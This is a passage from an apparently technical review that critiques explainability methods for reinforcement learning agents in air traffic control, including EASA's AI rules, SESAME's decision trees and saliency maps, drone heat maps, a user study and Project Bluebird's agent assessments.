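On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for binding requirements. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The rules build on the 2024 concept paper, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work. They cover Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later.

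This boundary separates collision avoidance systems by how they were trained. The proposal would seem to cover a network that compresses an ACAS X table, because the network learns from examples with known answers, which is supervised learning. The proposal would not cover a PPO network that learned to give the same advice by trial and error. It is less clear whether a distilled tree would be covered. Fitting the tree is supervised learning, but the answers come from a reinforcement learning agent, and the tree can inherit that agent's faults.

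On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA does not say in the announcement what an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent should contain.

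At Level 3, if nobody is present during the operation, no user can read an explanation in time to intervene. Explanations then have to serve the developers who check the system beforehand and the investigators who work out afterwards what happened. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, describes a proposal for an independent system to take over monitoring from a person. Such a system could raise an alarm when a decision tree disagrees with the network it approximates, as Gjærum and colleagues suggested for a human supervisor of their docking ship.

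Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the November 2025 proposal, whose comment period had closed in March. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. One session at the agency's conference in Cologne that week covered research on reinforcement learning. A cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial, on show at the conference, helps crews compare options. The company says that the crew can trace the assistant's reasoning and that the pilot still makes the decisions.

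The FAA has started from individual systems, working out with each applicant how theirs can meet the existing rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends introducing AI in small steps and distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. An ACAS X table compressed into a network and a PPO policy whose training stops before takeoff are both "learned" systems, although the European proposal would separate them by how they were trained.

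## Explanation methods tried on air traffic agents

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Collision avoidance systems step in only during the last minute before two aircraft would meet. Researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents to do parts of the controllers' job in simulators, and a few have tried to explain those agents. The most extensive attempt is SESAME, a framework by Guo and colleagues that combines a soft decision tree, a display of the traffic and LEG saliency maps.

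### SESAME's agents and displays

Guo and colleagues explained two versions of an air traffic agent, D2MAV-A and D2MAV-NC, which their group developed earlier. The traffic comes from the BlueSky simulator. Aircraft enter one of two busy sectors at random and follow fixed routes that cross. Each aircraft is a separate agent, but all of them run the same network. Every 12 seconds, when the radar updates their positions, each agent chooses to slow down, speed up or keep its speed. It loses reward for getting too close to another aircraft and for every change of speed.

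Controllers would see a soft tree distilled from the network. A "tree plot" draws each node as a grid of coloured squares, with a row for each of six aircraft and a column for each kind of input, such as speed or distance to an intersection. Larger, darker squares stand for larger weights. A tree with three levels has seven of these grids, far too many to study between radar updates, so a second display, the "trajectory plot", shows the aircraft on their routes and highlights only the input with the largest weight at each node on the tree's path. A text box gives the advised action and the reasons for it.

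Officials who certify the system have more time and would get LEG saliency maps of the network itself. To make one, Guo and colleagues randomly changed the aircraft's speeds and positions along their routes 1,000 times and measured how the probability of each action changed. They never shifted the advised aircraft, or aircraft on conflicting routes, past an intersection. This keeps the altered states much closer to real traffic than a Pacman screen with a grey square on it is to a real game.

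### How well the trees match the networks

Guo and colleagues measured fidelity on 100 simulated episodes. The soft trees in this table have an extra layer that puts all inputs on a common scale, which improved fidelity in most cases.

| Agent and sector | Soft tree, 1 level | Soft tree, 3 levels | Soft tree, 6 levels | Ordinary tree, 6 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-NC, sector A | 46.6% | 90.8% | 95.8% | 85.8% |
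| D2MAV-NC, sector B | 88.9% | 94.7% | 97.7% | 91.7% |
| D2MAV-A, sector A | 68.5% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| D2MAV-A, sector B | 57.5% | 79.0% | 88.2% | 71.3% |

Guo and colleagues compare these figures with random choice, which would match the network 33% of the time. A better comparison would be a tree that always gave the most common action, like the one that always held in the invented aircraft encounter. For D2MAV-NC in sector B, that tree would match the network at least 44% of the time, and perhaps far more. This follows from the 88.9% reached there by a tree with one level, which has only two leaves and so can recommend at most two of the three actions. The network must have chosen one of those two at least 88.9% of the time, and the more common of them at least half as often. Guo and colleagues also don't report fidelity separately for each action, so the disagreements could fall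 in quiet traffic or just when an aircraft needs to slow down.

The paper's example of the controller's display uses the three-level tree with 90.8% fidelity. With a decision every 12 seconds, that tree would disagree with the network about once every two minutes for each aircraft, and the display would then give reasons for an action that the agent did not choose. One snapshot of D2MAV-A in sector B contains 27 aircraft, and a three-level tree would mispredict the agent's action for roughly six of them at every update. Software could hide the explanation whenever the tree's action differs from the network's, but even when both produce the same action, the tree may reach it for different reasons.

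This makes the division between the two audiences look odd. The controller, who has seconds to decide, gets an explanation of an imperfect copy of the network, while the official, who has time to investigate, gets one computed from the network itself.

### What the trajectory plot adds to the tree

In the example, an aircraft slows down near an intersection. The plot highlights the aircraft's distance to its destination, the third intruder's distance to its own destination, and the aircraft's distance to the closest intruder. The distance to the closest intruder is an obvious reason to slow down. Guo and colleagues find the aircraft's distance to its destination sensible because its goal is to get there, and they take the third intruder's distance as a sign that the tree accounts for the wider situation.

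A tree's weights don't change after training, and every decision starts at the same top node, so the plot must always highlight the aircraft's distance to its destination, whether the aircraft is braking for a conflict or flying through empty airspace. A tree with three levels has only four paths through its nodes, so the plot can show at most four different sets of inputs. It adds no evidence about the agent beyond what the tree already contains. It also isn't a recorded trajectory, because it doesn't show what the agent will do next.

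Highlighting the input with the largest weight can also mislead, because an input's effect depends on its weight times its value. In the soft node for the encounter, 0.2τ − 0.01h + 1, suppose the altitude h averages zero and typically varies by 300 feet, while the time τ typically varies by 5 seconds. On a common scale, altitude has a weight of 3 (ignoring the sign) and time a weight of 1, so the plot would always highlight altitude, even when the intruder is exactly level and altitude contributes nothing to the node's result. Multiplying each weight by the current value, as Gjærum and colleagues did for their docking ship, would avoid this.

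### Aircraft 18, 14 and 22

The saliency example comes from D2MAV-A in sector B. Aircraft 18 is flying behind aircraft 14 and ahead of aircraft 22, which is on the same route. The network advises aircraft 18 to keep its speed. According to the map, moving 18 back towards 22, or 22 forward towards 18, would make the network more likely to advise acceleration. Guo and colleagues conclude that a safe gap to the aircraft behind is a major reason for holding speed. Two separate scores support this modest claim about one moment.

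Aircraft 14 is the closest to aircraft 18, yet its scores are small. Guo and colleagues suggest that because 18 is slower than all the aircraft around it, the ones behind deserve more attention than the ones ahead. They may be right, but they did not test this by, for example, making 18 faster than 14 in the simulator and checking whether 14's scores rise. The scores might stay low for another reason, such as an effect that has levelled off, as the value of descending does in state A of the encounter. Aircraft 14 was also accelerating, which Guo and colleagues read as a possible sign of learned cooperation. Since 14 runs the same network as 18, it may just have been reacting to its own surroundings.

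Guo and colleagues also looked for general patterns, which would help an official more than a single case. When two aircraft on different routes approach the same intersection, the closer one seems to speed up while the other slows down or keeps its speed. This held for three of the four pairs they describe. In the fourth, both aircraft accelerated. Using another saliency map, they attributed this to the second aircraft's need to stay ahead of two others. With only four examples, one of them an exception, this pattern is still a hypothesis. Counting how often it holds across many simulated episodes would be easy and much more convincing.

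The tree example and the saliency example explain different agents in different sectors, so the two methods cannot be compared on the same decision. SESAME shows that these displays can be built for busy traffic. No controllers or certification officials took part in the study, so it does not show whether the displays help their intended users.

### A no-fly zone that never moved

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a DQN to steer a single aircraft around a no-fly zone. The airspace is 40 by 40 nautical miles. The aircraft starts at the top centre (20, 39) and must reach the bottom centre (20, 0). The zone is a circle with a radius of 5 miles around (20, 20), on the straight line between the start and the target. At each step the agent can turn left by 5 degrees, turn right by 5 degrees or fly straight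 on. The network's six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

Mehmeti and colleagues present an episode in which the aircraft curves around a restricted zone and reaches the target. They computed the gradient of the largest Q-value with respect to each input throughout the flight and divided the result into three phases. At first, the zone and the target both matter. Between steps 150 and 200, the zone's coordinates have their highest scores, a pattern the researchers call "heightened awareness" of the restricted area. From step 200, the distance to the target dominates.

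The story fits the route well, but the data can't support it, because the zone was in the same place in every episode. The network always received 20 and 20 for its coordinates and never had a chance to learn what other values would mean. Suppose Q is the function that the network has learned, x is the first coordinate of the zone's centre, and k is any number. Then

Q + k(x − 20)

gives the same values as Q in every state the agent ever met, because x was always 20. The agent would fly exactly the same route, but the gradient for x would be larger by k. The number k could also vary with the aircraft's position. Networks with identical behaviour could therefore produce a peak near the zone, a peak somewhere else or no peak at all. Which of these appears depends on the network's random starting weights and the details of training.

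The score for the target has a related problem because the target never moved either, so the aircraft's position fully determines its distance to the target. The gradient for distance measures the effect of changing the distance while the position stays fixed, which cannot happen. The network could also get the same information from either input.

The agent may have learned only to fly a curve around the middle of the map, much as the agent in the grid world DistShift learned only to follow the wall. Moving the zone and watching the route would show whether the agent uses the coordinates. The saliency map would not mean much unless the zone were in different places during training.

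### Heat maps of what drones do

A heat map of actions avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on hypothetical inputs. Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues used such maps in *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) to study drones that climb or descend through layers of city traffic. They trained four agents with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns both a policy and a value function. One agent controlled only its vertical speed, while the others controlled two or all three of vertical speed, horizontal speed and heading. Each agent gained 1 point for reaching its target layer and lost 1 for coming too close to another drone.

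The maps' axes show how soon the drone will be closest to another and how far apart the two will then be, and the colour shows the average action. For the agent that controlled only vertical speed, the map changes abruptly at 50 metres, the minimum horizontal separation, so this agent acted differently depending on whether it was in conflict. The other three maps have no such change, so those agents also manoeuvred when there was no conflict, although the reward gave them no direct reason to.

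This helps to explain how well the agents did. One agent that controlled horizontal speed and heading came too close to other drones less often than MVP, a standard formula for resolving conflicts. But 0.33% of its conflicts ended with the drones too close, compared with 0.15% for MVP, so it must have got into fewer than half as many conflicts. Groot and colleagues conclude that its advantage came from preventing conflicts, and suggest adding this behaviour to formulas such as MVP, which are easier to explain. The maps also revealed a likely weakness in two other agents, which climbed and descended slowly and so spent longer exposed to traffic.

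The encounter has only two inputs, so a heat map would show the entire policy, including the agent's defect. A drone with full control has about 50 inputs, and the map averages over all but two. An average vertical speed of 2 metres per second could mean that the drone always climbs at that speed or alternates between 0 and 4. Groot and colleagues had to average the size of turns and ignore their direction, because left and right turns would have cancelled out. The map is therefore useful for finding broad habits but explains single manoeuvres poorly.

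### A study with 26 participants

In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, a thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, Hamm (2026) tested explanations with people. Hamm built three kinds in BlueSky-Gym, a reinforcement learning version of the BlueSky simulator. Saliency maps based on Shapley values show which aircraft influence the agent most, and heat maps show where its choice of action changes. The third kind changes the agent itself, so that readable rules determine which of several specialised parts is in control. A user can see whether the agent is following its route or avoiding another aircraft, but the rules don't explain the manoeuvre that the chosen part makes.

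The 26 participants came from industry and research. With the explanations, their understanding was 19% to 61% better, depending on the task. Trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale, and satisfaction was between 0.44 and 0.63. Because the satisfaction scores are below 1, the scale probably runs from −2 to 2, so the rise in trust would be little more than 5% of the range.

A large gain in understanding can reasonably come with only a small gain in trust, because people who understand an agent better should trust it more only if it is trustworthy, and a simulator prototype may not be. The main results are broken down by task, so they don't show which of the three explanations helped most. Hamm also discussed explainable AI at a workshop with specialists from Frequentis, a company in the air traffic industry (CAIML, *Workshop at industry partner Frequentis*, 2026).

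*Comparison of Explainability Approaches for Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Flight Maneuvers* (Kar, Banavar and colleagues, 2024) is about single aircraft rather than air traffic control. Its listed topics include an autonomous drone, a deep Q-network and a causal model, which is a type of explanation the other studies here do not use.

### Project Bluebird and the distance to real operations

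Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing UK airspace. A case study of the project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a PPO agent that recommends turns and altitude changes to a controller, who can accept, modify or reject them. The trial it describes in live London airspace is a "plausible near-future scenario" that has not taken place.

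The case study lists candidate explanation methods, including input perturbations and an analysis of the separate parts of the reward, but reports no finished method. For controllers, it suggests contrastive explanations, such as that the agent turned one aircraft left because another was closing from the right, and would not have if the other had been 5 nautical miles farther away. It also proposes monitoring the agent's value function for sudden drops. In the encounter, this would flag the state that VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS both miss, when the intruder is directly ahead with two seconds left, but the warning would come too late to help.

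In the case study, the agent has also passed Machine Basic Training, an assessment adapted from the course NATS gives its trainee controllers. This appears to be part of the scenario. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents, neither of which uses reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient routes. Assessors graded both unsatisfactory on safety in January 2025. After revisions, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025, but failed safety again. A later question in the case study is whether the reinforcement learning agent should take the same assessment.

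Trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the assessors found no case in which Hawk or Falcon broke this standard. But controllers must also give instructions that would keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction followed, and both agents repeatedly failed to do so. If an agent loses reward only when aircraft come too close, its training does little to teach this rule. A forecast of the aircraft's paths under the agent's current instructions would show the fault directly, whereas a saliency map would not reveal it.

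Bluebird's reinforcement learning experiments are much simpler than the imagined trial. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents in an artificial sector with either one aircraft or two at the same altitude. Because controllers should give as few instructions as possible, the system combines a burst of small commands into one, so three turns of 10 degrees become a single turn of 30. A saliency map of one decision would therefore explain only part of the instruction that the controller sees.

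In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (November 2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, handle simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision and, for Falcon, also drew its planned routes. In one case the controllers saw that Hawk treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a concern, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". An explanation should help people find faults like this in an agent's judgement.

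Falcon's plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to take in. The controllers' trust also depended on whether the agents controlled traffic competently, and repeated mistakes made them increasingly negative. These findings are preliminary and may not carry over to a PPO network. Hawk applies explicit rules to pick out the relevant aircraft, so the display can show exactly what it used. For a network, a saliency method would have to estimate which aircraft mattered, and that estimate would be uncertain.

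No operational system automates controllers' decisions, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues. The tools in use predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but leave the choice of instruction to the controller. ARGOS, a prototype from the European organisation Eurocontrol that relies on hand-written methods, comes closest but is not yet in service. SESAME's agents are further off because they can change only speed. Within Bluebird, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as difficult to verify and explain, and outlines Mallard, an agent that plans ahead using rules instead.
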